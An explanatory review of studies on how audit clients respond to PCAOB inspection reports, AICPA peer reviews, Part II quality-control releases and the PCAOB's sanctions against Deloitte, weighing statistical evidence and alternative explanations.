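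Clients might also discount findings that their auditor disputes. In 86 cases the firm had publicly disagreed with the inspectors, but excluding those reports barely changed the results. A later study of individual clients did find an effect. *The audit market effects of disputing a GAAP-deficient PCAOB inspection report* covers 100 auditors and their 805 clients. Auditors that disputed the findings were less likely to lose a client whose audit committee had accounting expertise, so at least some committees seem to have weighed both sides.

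If the findings had leaked before publication, clients might have left early, outside the 12-month window. Lennox and Pittman therefore counted client changes again around the end of the inspection fieldwork, and still found nothing significant. They also found nothing significant when they tested large and small firms separately, or early and late inspections separately. Because some companies want a lax auditor, they also dropped 484 dismissals in which the company's filings mentioned issues such as illegal acts or disagreements over accounting, and the result stayed the same.

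These checks make several sources of bias less likely, but they add little evidence that clients ignored the reports. Splitting the sample leaves fewer firms in each part, which makes a real effect harder to detect. An average over all of a firm's clients can also hide a reaction by the few whose audits the inspectors criticised. In *When the PCAOB Talks, Who Listens?*, Abbott, Gunny and Zhang looked for reactions by individual clients instead.

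### An effect the test could have missed

The gap of 0.113 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.01 to 0.24, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a fairly large one.

Losing one client lowers the score by 0.69 for a firm with no other changes. A gap of 0.113 would therefore arise if about one in six firms with several deficiencies lost a client it would otherwise have kept. At the top of the interval, the share would be about one in three. The median firm in the sample had only three clients, so a single loss was serious for many of these firms.

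The later article *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* cites Lennox and Pittman among the research that found "little evidence that adverse inspection reports trigger auditor switching" in the US. That describes their result fairly, but Lennox and Pittman's own summary is that clients do not perceive the reports as valuable signals of audit quality, a stronger claim than an insignificant result can support.

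### Clients did respond to peer reviews

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) ran the peer review programme. Every three years, reviewers interviewed a firm's staff, checked a sample of its work papers, and gave an opinion on its quality controls. An unmodified opinion meant that they had found nothing serious, though it could list lesser weaknesses. Researchers call an unmodified opinion that listed no weaknesses "clean". A modified opinion meant serious weaknesses, and an adverse opinion meant very serious ones.

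The AICPA published peer review opinions and advertised the programme in banking magazines, and small firms could use a clean opinion to win clients from bigger rivals. In a 2001 survey, 28 percent of audit committees had looked at these opinions before choosing an auditor.

Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, examined 1,001 of these reviews, issued between 1997 and 2003. Over the next 12 months, firms with clean opinions grew their client count by 3.5 percent on average. Firms with unmodified opinions that listed weaknesses lost 0.3 percent of their clients, and firms with modified or adverse opinions lost 6.8 percent. Only 41 firms were in this last group, and 12 of them shrank while two grew. Even without those 41 firms, Hilary and Lennox found that firms did better after a clean opinion and worse after one that listed more weaknesses.

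Hilary and Lennox tested whether clients already knew which firms were bad and were leaving them anyway. If so, the losses should have started before the opinions came out, but they found no link between opinions and client changes in the 12 months before. They also judged which weaknesses clients could have seen for themselves, and found that client changes were related only to the hidden ones. This is weaker evidence than the timing, because they counted only 160 of the 1,125 weaknesses as visible and could easily have missed a real effect of so few. Finally, they looked at gains and losses separately, and found that the opinions predicted both. Existing clients may already know a firm's faults, but companies looking for a new auditor usually do not.

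Lennox and Pittman later extended the sample through the end of 2007, to 1,982 reviews, and scored the reviews the same way as the PCAOB reports. Their sample includes the earlier reviews, so their results do not independently confirm the earlier ones.

| Peer review opinion | Reviews | Mean score | Firms with a net gain | Firms with a net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,018 | 0.085 | 17% | 8% |
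| Unmodified, with weaknesses | 900 | 0.039 | 18% | 15% |
| Modified or adverse | 64 | −0.176 | 6% | 27% |

All the differences between these mean scores are significant. The gap between the best and worst groups is 0.261, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Grades and quality control

Lennox and Pittman attribute the contrast to two things that peer reviews disclosed and PCAOB reports do not: an overall opinion, which works as a grade, and the faults in the firm's quality control system, which the PCAOB normally keeps secret. Hilary and Lennox had warned in 2005 that this secrecy would make it harder for clients to judge audit firms.

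Lennox and Pittman tested the explanation by dividing the weaknesses in the peer reviews into faults in quality control and faults in particular audits. Quality control faults predicted client losses, with a coefficient of −0.089. The coefficient for faults in particular audits was −0.042 and not significant. Most PCAOB reports disclose only this second kind of fault in their public part. The peer reviews' overall opinion also mattered, even after accounting for the number of weaknesses.

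The explanation is plausible, but a significant estimate and an insignificant one may not differ significantly. The two coefficients differ by 0.047, with a margin of error of about 0.09 by a rough calculation that treats them as independent. The same problem affects the main comparison, where the gap was 0.261 for peer reviews and 0.113 for PCAOB reports. If the true gaps were equal, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

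The comparison is also uneven because modified and adverse opinions went to the worst 3 percent of reviewed firms, while 27 percent of PCAOB reports listed several deficiencies. One would expect clients to react more strongly to the rarer result. The gap in scores for a more ordinary difference, between clean peer reviews and unmodified ones with weaknesses, was only 0.046, less than half the gap for PCAOB reports. It was statistically significant because the two groups contained 1,918 reviews.

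In 2004, once PCAOB inspections had begun, peer reviewers stopped looking at audits of public companies and covered only those of private ones, which casts further doubt on the explanation. The table below shows how much a firm's score changed if its report listed one weakness instead of none, as estimated from Lennox and Pittman's regressions.

| Type of report | Period | Change in score | 95% interval |
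|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review, old format | 1997 to early 2004 | −0.06 | −0.10 to −0.03 |
| Peer review, new format | 2004–2007 | −0.01 | −0.05 to 0.04 |
| PCAOB inspection | 2005–2007 | −0.04 | −0.11 to 0.03 |

(A weakness in a peer review is a systematic problem at the firm, while a PCAOB report lists each serious defect in each audit, so the rows are only roughly comparable.)

The new peer reviews still gave an overall opinion and disclosed quality control faults, but they had much less effect on public companies. Firms still lost clients after a modified or adverse opinion, but the loss was only about a fifth as large by this measure. Lennox and Pittman suggest that public companies cared less about reviews that no longer covered audits like theirs. That makes sense for faults in particular audits, but less for quality control faults, because poor staff training presumably affects all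 of a firm's audits.

Another possibility is that companies became less responsive to all such reports after 2004. All the PCAOB reports in the sample come from that later period, while most of the evidence that clients responded to peer reviews comes from the earlier one. In the years when both kinds of report existed, the estimated effect of a listed weakness was, if anything, larger for PCAOB reports, but both estimates are too imprecise for the difference to mean much.

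The AICPA also published peer reviews as soon as they were complete, while PCAOB reports came out months after the inspections ended. Lennox and Pittman's check for leaks does not show whether clients would have responded to the same findings if they had been published sooner.

### Reviewers whom the firms chose

Most firms picked their own peer reviewer, a flaw that PCAOB inspections do not share. In 914 of the 1,001 reviews that Hilary and Lennox studied, the reviewed firm chose a single firm to review it. The AICPA did ban reciprocal reviews, so two firms could not approve each other.

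Firms used this freedom more often after a modified or adverse opinion. Of the 26 firms that received one, 18 (69 percent) had a different reviewer the next time, compared with 283 of the other 881 (32 percent). Lennox and Pittman found only weak evidence that switching led to better opinions, but reviewers who wanted to keep the work had a reason to be lenient.

Hilary and Lennox also found that reviewers gave better opinions to firms they did not compete with. The data cannot show whether competitors were too harsh or the other reviewers were too soft. Deloitte's clean review of Arthur Andersen in December 2001 became the best-known embarrassment, because Andersen admitted shortly afterward that it had shredded documents about its client Enron.

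So clients responded to opinions from a review system that was probably too lenient. If reviewers hardly ever give a bad opinion, a client has good reason to worry when its auditor gets one, though a clean opinion deserves less trust. PCAOB inspectors, by contrast, found at least one deficiency at more than half the firms in the sample, so one deficiency did not set a firm apart.

### Reasons to keep a criticised auditor

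A client can take a report seriously and still keep its auditor. It may expect the firm to fix the problem, especially with a regulator watching, and a new auditor would have to learn the company's business. Acito, Hogan and Mergenthaler (2018), in *The Effects of PCAOB Inspections on Auditor-Client Relationships*, measured how exposed each Big Four client was to the areas of accounting in which inspectors had faulted its auditor. They found that more exposed clients paid higher audit fees. These clients may have responded to the reports by paying for extra work on the weak areas, which a count of dismissals would miss, or the auditors may have done that work on their own initiative and passed on the cost.

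Switching costs and the expectation that firms will fix their weaknesses don't easily explain why clients responded to peer reviews but not to PCAOB reports. Changing auditors was also costly under peer review, and firms with weaknesses had to send the AICPA a plan for correcting them. These factors could explain the difference only if switching became harder after 2004, or if clients trusted corrections more when the PCAOB supervised them.

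Even clients of the largest firms leave when the news is bad enough. In 2017 it became public that KPMG had obtained confidential PCAOB inspection plans. *Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss*, by McKenna, Pevzner and colleagues, found signs that KPMG's clients left at a higher rate afterwards. A scandal over stolen information is much worse news than a list of deficiencies, so the clients' reaction gives little idea of how they would treat an ordinary report. But it does suggest that switching costs alone cannot explain why clients stay.

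Client losses are also an imperfect sign that companies want better audits. *Essays on the Value of Audit Quality and Auditor Transparency for Clients* (Erinc, 2021) studies companies involved in financial misconduct. Inspection findings about their auditor may expose these companies to regulators, so a company could leave a criticised auditor to avoid attention. Lennox and Pittman's check on lax auditors would catch such a company only if its filings mentioned the trouble.

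### Inspected and uninspected auditors abroad

A study of US firms can compare good reports with bad ones, but it cannot measure how much clients value inspection itself, because the PCAOB inspects all the competitors. Researchers can look instead at other countries, where audit firms that work on the audit of any SEC-registered company are subject to PCAOB inspection and local competitors that do no such work are not.

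Aobdia and Shroff (2017), in *Regulatory oversight and auditor market share*, found that inspected firms outside the US gained 4 to 6 percent in market share from competitors after the PCAOB published its reports on them. According to a draft with the same title (Aobdia and Shroff, 2016), they used data from 36 countries between 2003 and 2013 and measured market share as the percentage of a country's public companies that a firm audited. They compared the change in a firm's share in the year after its report with that firm's changes in other years, and with the changes at uninspected firms in the same country and year. This removes the effects of local economic conditions and of a firm's steady growth or decline.

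The gain was 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points for an average firm, or between two and five extra clients in a country with 500 public companies.

Local companies can learn from a published report that the PCAOB inspects the audit firm, and what the inspectors found. The average gain mostly reflects the fact of inspection, because it compares inspected firms with uninspected ones regardless of what the reports contained. Isolating the effect of the findings requires comparing inspected firms with each other. In the 2016 draft, firms with many deficiencies gained no market share, and neither did firms whose quality control the PCAOB had publicly criticised. The published article is milder about the firms with many deficiencies, describing their gains as "significantly smaller".

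Even if the draft's stronger finding is right, a bad report only removed the benefit a firm got from being inspected, and on average left it no worse off than competitors the PCAOB had not inspected. Clients may have reasoned that an auditor with known faults, which a regulator was requiring it to fix, was no worse a choice than one whose faults were unknown.

Some of the gain may have come from better auditing, which an inspection can prompt and clients may notice without reading the report. Because reports are published months after inspections, any effect of the report would appear at around the same time as the effect of better auditing. But if better auditing explained all of the gain, firms with many deficiencies should have gained at least as much, since they had the most to improve. Their smaller gains suggest that the findings, or clients' own knowledge of the same faults, also mattered.

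The foreign result may not carry over to the US. Audit Analytics' *The PCAOB’s Effect on Auditor Market Share* gives the draft's estimates by level of corruption. Inspected firms gained 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points of market share in more corrupt countries, but showed no clear gain in less corrupt ones, where the estimates ranged from −0.4 to 0.4. Clients probably value inspection by a foreign regulator most where local oversight is weak, and US companies already had the SEC and the threat of lawsuits.

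Some further evidence from abroad suggests that the content of a report matters. In *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections*, Shroff (2020) studied companies' financing and investment rather than their choice of auditor, and his estimates suggest that companies responded when their auditor received a report free of deficiencies. A company with a well-regarded auditor may find it easier to raise money, so it can benefit from a good report without changing auditors. A count of clients gained and lost would not include this benefit.

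## Dismissals of small audit firms after serious findings

Studies that follow individual companies, instead of totaling the clients each audit firm gained and lost, do find that clients leave after bad inspection results. The effect is clearest at small audit firms, where a company can often tell that a finding concerns its own audit. It is less certain that the published reports cause the departures, because a company can hear about a finding from its auditor months before publication, and companies with accounting problems often change auditors anyway.

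### Auditors that missed accounting errors

In *When the PCAOB Talks, Who Listens?*, Abbott and colleagues sorted the reports on triennially inspected firms into clean, GAAS-deficient and GAAP-deficient. They treated GAAP-deficient reports as the most serious because in these the PCAOB alleged that the auditor had approved misstated accounts. Clients of GAAP-deficient firms were more likely to dismiss their auditor and hire another triennially inspected firm without such a report.

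Abbott and colleagues explain these dismissals as a signal to investors. A company that wants to look well run has a reason to drop an auditor with a public GAAP finding. If so, the effect should be larger where managers are being watched. It was larger at companies with an independent and expert audit committee, large outside shareholders, or greater agency conflicts (more room for managers to act against the owners' interests). Random turnover would not produce that pattern, though a strong audit committee may also notice poor auditing without the PCAOB's help.

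The choice of new auditor is weaker evidence than the dismissals because GAAP findings were rare. Only about 7 percent of the early reports in Hermanson and colleagues' sample disclosed an inspection-driven restatement, so a company that picked a new small auditor at random would usually have chosen one without a GAAP finding.

Abbott and colleagues also checked whether companies used the report to bargain for a lower fee, or looked for an auditor less likely to warn that the company could go out of business. They found no evidence of either in the following year.

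### Findings that belong to one company

Most clients in that study could not be sure that the GAAP finding was about them. *Client Responses to Non-Compliant Audits* (Swanquist, 2014) avoided this problem by using reports from 2005–2012 on firms where the PCAOB had inspected every client's audit. When a finding could only concern one audit, clients dismissed deficient auditors at nearly twice the rate of non-deficient ones.

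The PCAOB's *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* reports that an average of 11 percent of companies changed auditors each year between 2005 and 2024. If clients of the non-deficient firms left at about that rate, then clients of the deficient firms, who were about twice as likely to leave, left at a rate of roughly 21 percent. The true rates at tiny audit firms are probably higher. Bourveau, Fluharty-Jaidee and colleagues, in *The Landscape of Auditing in U.S. Capital Markets*, found that switching stayed common among clients of smaller firms while it declined at the Big Four. Even so, most clients of the deficient firms probably kept an auditor whose work on their own accounts the PCAOB had publicly faulted.

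Swanquist then found some evidence in a larger sample that the smallest firms suffered disproportionately. Brian Daugherty, an accounting professor at the University of Wisconsin, likewise told Compliance Week that firms with a single public client suffered most.

The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Raul Carrega, CPA* (2026) illustrates what a small firm's client can learn from an inspection report. The firm, in Newport Beach, California, audits one public company, an industrial business. The auditor did not test whether the company had earned the revenue it booked. He let the company itself send the letters asking outsiders to confirm its convertible debt, which defeats their purpose, and he missed errors in its disclosures about derivatives. Under the older labels, this would be a GAAP-deficient report.

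But the audit was for a fiscal year that ended in 2023, more than 29 months before the report came out in June 2026. In 2023, the PCAOB had reviewed another of the firm's audits and found it deficient too. The firm still had one public client two years later, possibly the same one. The inspectors saw no persuasive evidence that the client's audit committee had approved the engagement in advance, as the rules require. An audit committee that may not have hired the auditor seems unlikely to dismiss him over an inspection report. This fits the finding by Abbott and colleagues that independent, expert committees react more.

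### Learning from the report or from the auditor

Clients can react to an inspection without reading anything the PCAOB publishes. In *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process*, Aobdia (2018) used nonpublic data to study what happened after inspections of individual audits. Companies were more likely to change auditors if their inspected audit received a Part I finding, and less likely if it received none.

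The second half of that result is hard to attribute to the published reports. Because the reports omit audits without findings, a company whose audit firm has many clients cannot learn from them that its own audit passed. The auditor may have told the company. Or the company may have responded to a change in the auditor's work, because Aobdia also found that firms put more effort into an audit after a finding, and less after an inspection without one. A company could resent the extra questions, or enjoy the easier audit, without knowing about the inspection.

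The same doubt applies to the companies Swanquist studied. An audit firm's only client will often hear about an inspection while it is going on, because inspectors may interview the chair of the client's audit committee and the auditor may have to redo some tests. The higher dismissal rate shows that inspection results matter to clients, but these companies might have dismissed their auditors even if the PCAOB had published nothing. One way to separate the effect of the published report from that of the inspection would be to compare dismissals between the end of fieldwork and publication with dismissals after publication.

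The companies' choice of new auditor is better evidence that somebody read the reports, because a company has no private source on the inspections of firms it has never hired. Daugherty told Compliance Week that companies leaving a deficient firm mostly chose one with a clean report or no published report yet. Only 12 percent moved to another firm with a deficient report.

Just over half of the 545 inspection reports in Lennox and Pittman's sample listed at least one deficiency. If the companies had chosen new auditors at random, as few as 12 percent would have moved to a firm with a reported deficiency only if nearly four in five of the new auditors had no published report. That is conceivable in the first year or two of inspections but unlikely later. So some of these companies, or their advisers, probably used the reports to choose a new auditor, even if they had learned about the old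 one in some other way.

### When the auditor disputes a finding

Some audit firms dispute the inspectors' findings in their published response to the draft report. *The audit market effects of disputing a GAAP-deficient PCAOB inspection report*, which draws on 113 such reports, found that clients whose audit committees had accounting expertise were less likely to dismiss firms that disputed the findings.

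This may be evidence that somebody reads the reports closely, but there is another possible explanation. A GAAP finding is a criticism of a client's accounts as well as of the audit, so an auditor who disputes it is also defending the client. A company that believes its accounts were right has a reason to keep an auditor who agrees, and an audit committee that knows accounting can be more confident in that belief. It would help to know whether the effect also appears among the auditor's other clients, whose accounts nobody had questioned. The sample is also effectively smaller than its 805 clients suggest, because they have only 100 auditors, and each auditor's decision to dispute or not applies to about eight clients on average.

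Audit committees would learn less from a firm's objection to a finding if firms objected routinely for legal reasons, rather than only when they thought the finding was wrong. The law firm King & Spalding advises audit firms to object as early as their response to the inspectors' comment form, so that their record is consistent if they later challenge the finding before the Board or the SEC. Raul Carrega's firm sent no written response, so its client has only the PCAOB's version.

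### Clients of the Big Four

Large audit firms seem to lose fewer clients over inspection findings, which Daugherty attributes to their biggest clients' lack of alternatives. But a company that needs a Big Four auditor can switch to another Big Four firm, and Acito and colleagues looked for signs of such switching.

Researchers used textual analysis to measure each client's exposure to its auditor's weak areas. An airline with many leased aircraft, for example, would be heavily exposed if inspectors had criticised its auditor's work on leases. Smaller clients, but not larger ones, were more likely to change auditors when their exposure was high compared with what it would have been at the other large firms. Companies that moved from one Big Four firm to another tended to have lower exposure afterwards.

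Some of that fall is automatic, since a company with an unusually badly matched auditor will probably find a better match wherever it goes. Switching costs are a likelier reason for the restriction to smaller clients than bargaining power, because Acito and colleagues found that bargaining power affected the link between exposure and fees but not the link between exposure and turnover.

In a study in Erinc's thesis, Erinc and Angela Pettinicchio modeled each year's auditor appointment as a choice among the Big Four and an outside option. The study covers 42,495 company-years from 2005 to 2018. The model estimates how much each auditor's inspection record, fee, industry expertise and existing relationship with the client affect its chance of being chosen. Erinc and Pettinicchio had to estimate the fees of auditors that a company did not hire, because those fees are unobservable. A one-standard-deviation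 improvement in an auditor's inspection record raised its chance of appointment by about 2 percent. The effect was positive for clients below the median size and negative for larger ones.

A 2 percent effect is small, and the model may overstate how often companies choose an auditor. Companies in the sample had kept their auditor for seven and a half years on average, so most of the "choices" were renewals of a decision made before the latest report. The negative result for large companies more likely reflects which large clients each firm already had than a preference for auditors with more deficiencies.

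### Resignations, closures and troubled clients

An auditor may also leave a client or the market. Daugherty counts both resignations and dismissals as client losses, and says some deficient firms stopped auditing public companies. *Costs and Benefits of a Risk-Based PCAOB Inspection Regime* (2024) found that auditors were more likely to resign from clients whose audits were at greater risk of inspection. Abbott and colleagues and Swanquist report effects for dismissals, which exclude open resignations but could still include cases where a company "dismisses" an auditor that has already said it wants to stop.

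Closures probably do not explain much of the general pattern, because Bourveau and colleagues found that most firms that gave up their PCAOB registration had done very little auditing of public companies. This evidence is weaker for the smallest firms, since a firm with only one public client also does very little of this auditing. If a bad inspection leads its owner to give up that work, the client has to find a new auditor whatever it thinks of the report.

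Criticised auditors may also become stricter, and clients may leave for that reason. *Are PCAOB-Identified Audit Deficiencies Associated with a Change in Reporting Decisions* (2011) found that small firms with deficiencies were more likely to issue going concern opinions to distressed clients after their inspection than before, but found only limited evidence of a change at firms with clean reports. Companies dislike such opinions, and *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* cites earlier research suggesting that auditors who give bad opinions on internal control also risk dismissal. If clients were leaving to avoid strictness, their new auditors should have given them milder going concern opinions, but Abbott and colleagues found no evidence of this.

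It is harder to rule out the clients' own troubles as an explanation. According to the PCAOB, 29 percent of companies with a serious restatement had changed auditors in the year before it, compared with the usual 11 percent. This must be partly because new auditors find old errors. Still, companies with bad accounts change auditors about two and a half times as often as others, a bigger difference than Swanquist found between deficient and non-deficient auditors. Struggling companies are also harder to audit, so their auditors get more findings. An unknown share of Swanquist's result could therefore come from companies that would have changed auditors without any inspection. This matters less for Abbott and colleagues' result, because most of the clients in their comparison were not the ones with the alleged errors.

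### Companies that may want a weak auditor

Other companies seem to use the reports for the opposite of their intended purpose. Erinc studied companies that shareholders had sued over alleged misreporting between 2005 and 2018, leaving out cases that courts threw out early. The sample has 1,178 company-years and 55 auditor dismissals. For each company-year, Erinc measured how similar the lawsuit's wording was to that of the auditor's latest inspection findings, then subtracted its average similarity to other auditors' findings. A company accused of booking sales too early would score high if inspectors had just criticised its auditor's work on revenue.

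A one-standard-deviation increase in this score was associated with a 3-percentage-point increase in the chance of dismissal, which is large when only 4 or 5 percent of companies dismiss their auditor in a year. Erinc interprets this to mean that managers with something to hide feared that the auditor or the PCAOB would now look harder at the area they were manipulating. A high overall deficiency rate was associated with fewer dismissals, though that estimate is statistically weaker.

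The companies' next choices of auditor only partly support this. Before the dismissals, 48 of the 55 had a Big Four auditor, and afterwards only 34 did, so many moved to firms that the PCAOB may inspect less often. The 34 moved to auditors with worse inspection records, with an average deficiency rate of 37 percent instead of 32. But their similarity scores hardly changed, although lowering that score was supposed to be the reason for leaving. Companies that dismissed their auditor were also sued 207 days later than the others, counting from the start of the alleged misconduct. That difference may be partly an artefact, because a longer scheme leaves more time to change auditors.

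An audit firm can grow despite terrible inspection findings, as BF Borgers of Colorado did. The PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022) records deficiencies in all ten audits reviewed, after eight out of nine in 2019. Between those two inspections, the firm went from 80 public company clients to 168. In 2022, inspectors found all 11 audits they reviewed deficient, according to Accounting Today's *SEC shuts down auditor BF Borgers*. Fortune (2024) reported that in 2023 the firm still ranked eighth in the country by number of public clients, nine clients behind BDO. In May 2024, the SEC (2024) accused it of deliberate failures affecting more than 1,500 filings and of fabricating audit documents. The firm and its owner accepted permanent suspensions.

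Some of the new clients may have signed up before the 2019 findings were public, and others may have wanted a cheap audit. But about 84 percent of the firm's clients traded over the counter, where the big exchanges' rules on audit committees don't apply. Such companies have fewer of the watchful directors and large shareholders that made clients react in the study by Abbott and colleagues.

### Why market shares barely moved

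Most of the apparent conflict between these results and Lennox and Pittman's disappears when both are put on the same scale. Lennox and Pittman found no clear change in client numbers after bad reports.

If a bad report doubled the chance that a one-client firm loses its client, from 11 to 22 percent, the average score of such firms on Lennox and Pittman's scale would fall by about 0.08 (0.11 × 0.69), because losing an only client lowers a firm's score by 0.69. They estimated a fall of 0.04 for one listed weakness, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 0.11 to a rise of 0.03. That interval includes a fall of 0.08, so their estimate does not rule out a doubling of dismissals.

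The effect on the score is even smaller at larger firms. If a firm has 50 clients, and the chance of leaving doubles only for the two whose audits were deficient, its expected losses rise from 5.5 clients to 5.72. The score depends on the logarithm of one plus the number of clients lost, so it falls by about 0.03 (ln 6.72 − ln 6.5). No test on a few hundred firms would reliably detect a change that small. Lennox and Pittman tested small firms separately, but 157 of their reports concerned one-client firms. If about half of those reports listed a deficiency, a doubling in the chance of leaving would have had slightly less than an even chance of being statistically significant.

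Lennox and Pittman found no difference in the reaction to reports that disclosed GAAP violations or restatements, so severity explains less than one might expect. But if such reports were as rare as in Hermanson's sample, Lennox and Pittman had only about 40 of them. Abbott and colleagues followed companies rather than audit firms, so they were better able to account for each client's audit committee and shareholders.

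The period studied may also matter. Lennox and Pittman studied inspection reports through 2007, when companies had little experience with them, while Swanquist studied reports through 2012. Swanquist found no evidence that the reaction had weakened since the early years, though it could have grown stronger.

Little of this evidence is recent, and findings have become more common since. Soyoung Ho of Thomson Reuters reports that the deficiency rate for all firms rose from 29 percent in 2020 to 46 percent in 2023, then fell to 39 percent in 2024. When nearly half of inspected audits are deficient, a deficiency does less to set a firm apart, and a company that wants to leave has fewer firms without deficiencies to choose from. Small firms may therefore have lost fewer clients over a typical finding in those years than in the years Swanquist studied.

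## What happened when quality control criticisms became public

Lennox and Pittman thought clients made little use of PCAOB reports because the reports initially leave out faults in a firm's quality control, which clients had responded to when peer reviews reported them. If a firm fails to fix these faults within 12 months, the PCAOB publishes them by releasing Part II of its report. If Lennox and Pittman were right, these firms should then lose clients. An early study found that they do, but a later one found that the losses began before the release.

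### What a release adds, and when

By the time Part II comes out, Part I has been public for at least a year, so the release adds only what the PCAOB had withheld. The release date is also known, so researchers can check whether clients leave afterward and compare the firm with others that had no release.

When the PCAOB releases Part II of a report, clients learn both what it criticized and that it thought the firm had not fixed the problems. A client might leave only because the PCAOB thought the problems remained. Immediate publication would reveal only the criticisms, so even a strong reaction to releases would not show that clients would react to immediate publication.

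The firms whose criticisms became public are also an unusual group. According to *No news is bad news* (Johnson, Reichelt and Soileau 2018), most inspection reports have a nonpublic Part II, so criticisms are common. If a firm fixes the problems in time, the criticisms stay nonpublic, so researchers can study only the firms that didn't.

The criticisms also became public after a delay. The PCAOB (2025) announced 11 releases on 3 February 2025, two of which concerned Deloitte and Grant Thornton. The original reports on the other nine firms dated from February to November 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues for Fourth Year* (2025), so the public had waited between 27 and 35 months for the rest of those reports.

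The delay was even longer for Michael T. Studer CPA, a firm in Freeport, New York, with seven public company clients. In February 2026 the PCAOB released the quality control criticisms from its December 2022 report on the firm. It had published a newer inspection report a year earlier, so clients could read about deficiencies in the firm's more recent audits before they could read about its older management problems.

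The criticisms are old by the time they are released, which should weaken the reaction. But they are released only for firms that failed to fix the problems, which should strengthen it. There is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

### Clients who left before the release

Nagy (2014) found that audit firms lost market share after the PCAOB released its Part II criticisms of them. *Audit quality following regulatory enforcement* cites this study among the evidence that auditors lose clients when their problems become public. On its face, the result supports Lennox and Pittman's explanation.

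Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich (2018), in *Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information to the market?*, tested again whether clients react when criticisms of an audit firm's quality control are released. They used a difference-in-differences regression to compare changes in market share between firms whose criticisms were released and firms whose were not. After controlling for each firm's change in market share in the previous year, they found no evidence that clients reacted.

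Controlling for a firm's earlier client losses can eliminate the apparent effect of a release. Suppose, for example, that a firm had 60 clients a year before the PCAOB released its Part II, 54 at the time of the release, and 48 a year later, while similar firms without a release kept 60 throughout. If we compare only the year after the release, it appears to have caused the firm to lose six clients. But the firm had also lost six the year before, when Part II was still secret. If such losses usually continue at the same pace, the firm would have lost six more anyway, and the estimated effect of the release is zero.

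The control does not remove every effect. If firms that lose six clients in one year typically lose three in the next, the regression would attribute the other three of this firm's six later losses to the release. If the firm had kept all its clients until the release and then lost six, the estimate would stay at six.

However, this control can hide a reaction to the criticisms themselves. Clients who heard about them privately would have left early, and their departure would look like part of an existing decline. Buslepp and colleagues think this is roughly what happened. Firms criticized for their audit performance lost market share after Part I was published, while firms criticized for their management lost it between the end of the 12-month repair period and the publication of Part II. The researchers conclude that clients already knew what Part II would contain.

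Public information can explain the losses after Part I, because the criticisms of audit performance probably rest on many of the same bad audits that Part I describes. The later losses are harder to explain this way, because Part I contains little about a firm's management and the PCAOB announces nothing when the 12 months run out. Clients might have heard from the auditor that it was struggling to fix the problems. But they may also have noticed the bad management through late work or constant changes of staff, without knowing anything about the inspection.

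Another possibility is that some firms were already giving up public company audits. A firm that plans to leave the market has little reason to spend money fixing its quality control, so it would both lose clients and have its criticisms published. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* (Udeh, 2017) gives some support to this. Using 158 disclosed Part II reports from 2004 to 2012, Udeh found that the number of published quality control faults affected small US firms' decisions to deregister from the PCAOB. Firms that later deregistered were also more likely to be dismissed by clients.

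Udeh also found that most dismissals and resignations came within a year of the release. That looks like a reaction, but it is hard to interpret without the rate in the year before, and Buslepp and colleagues' result complicates that comparison. Resignations are also the auditor's decision, so they don't show what clients thought.

### Deloitte's sanction in 2007 and its Part II in 2011

The evidence on large firms is easy to misread because Deloitte had two separate embarrassments. In December 2007 the PCAOB sanctioned Deloitte, its first sanction of a Big Four firm. A sanction is a penalty for misconduct that the PCAOB imposes through a disciplinary order. In October 2011 the PCAOB released Part II of its report on Deloitte's 2007 inspection. A PCAOB spokeswoman said at the time that the release was not a disciplinary action, according to Treasury & Risk's *PCAOB Faults Deloitte on Audits*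 (2011).

Dee, Lulseged and Zhang (2011) found that the share prices of Deloitte's clients fell on news of the PCAOB's sanction against the firm. In a later summary, *Should PCAOB Disciplinary Proceedings Be Made Public?* (2012), they point out that the order revealed quality control problems that the public had not known about. They interpreted the fall as a sign that investors trusted the clients' accounts less.

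Boone, Khurana and Raman (2015), in *Did the 2007 PCAOB Disciplinary Order against Deloitte Impose Actual Costs*, found that clients also reacted. Compared with the rest of the Big Four, Deloitte became less able to keep clients and win new ones over the three years after the order, and its fees grew more slowly. Yet the usual measures showed little or no difference in audit quality between Deloitte and its rivals before or after the order. Those measures are crude, so Deloitte's audits may still have been worse in ways they missed.

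*Investor and client responses to the first PCAOB sanction* (Muriel, 2013) found the reaction among particular groups of clients with December year-ends. In industries with a lot of litigation, the odds that a US client dismissed its auditor after the sanction were 180 percent higher at Deloitte than at the other large firms. Among US clients that had kept their auditor for more than three years, the odds were 107 percent higher. If the other firms lost 5 percent of such clients in a year, Deloitte would lose about 13 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second.

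So even a Big Four firm can lose some clients when criticism of its quality control becomes public. It is less clear whether the same criticism would have had that effect in an inspection report, because the order carried a penalty and was the first of its kind.

The novelty of the first sanction seems to have mattered. Boone, Khurana and Raman (2019), in *Audit Market Response to PCAOB Censures of US Big 4 Firms*, found that investors and audit committees no longer responded negatively to the next two sanctions, of Ernst & Young in February 2012 and Deloitte again in October 2013. They argue that the market had learned to ignore sanctions unrelated to the firm's overall audit quality. The fines also gave clients little reason to worry about the firms' finances, since the largest was $2 million and each firm had revenues of at least $20 billion.

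In Deloitte's Part II, inspectors who had visited the firm's New York headquarters and 18 other offices criticised how it weighed clients' asset valuations and tax assumptions. They also found no formal system for monitoring what services its foreign affiliates performed. Cooley's *PCAOB Eviscerates Deloitte*, a law firm's note, adds that where clients had to change their accounting, the auditors had failed to consult the firm's top experts. The tax criticisms were specific enough that Drake, Goldman and Lusch (2016), in *Do Income Tax-Related Deficiencies in Publicly Disclosed PCAOB Part II Reports Influence...*, could study how Deloitte's fixes affected its clients' tax accounts.

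But the PCAOB had written the report in 2008, about audits from 2007, and Deloitte had elected a new chief executive six months before the release. Muriel found only limited evidence that share prices reacted, and no strong evidence that investors put less weight on the earnings Deloitte's clients reported. Muriel measured this weight by how far share prices moved on earnings news.

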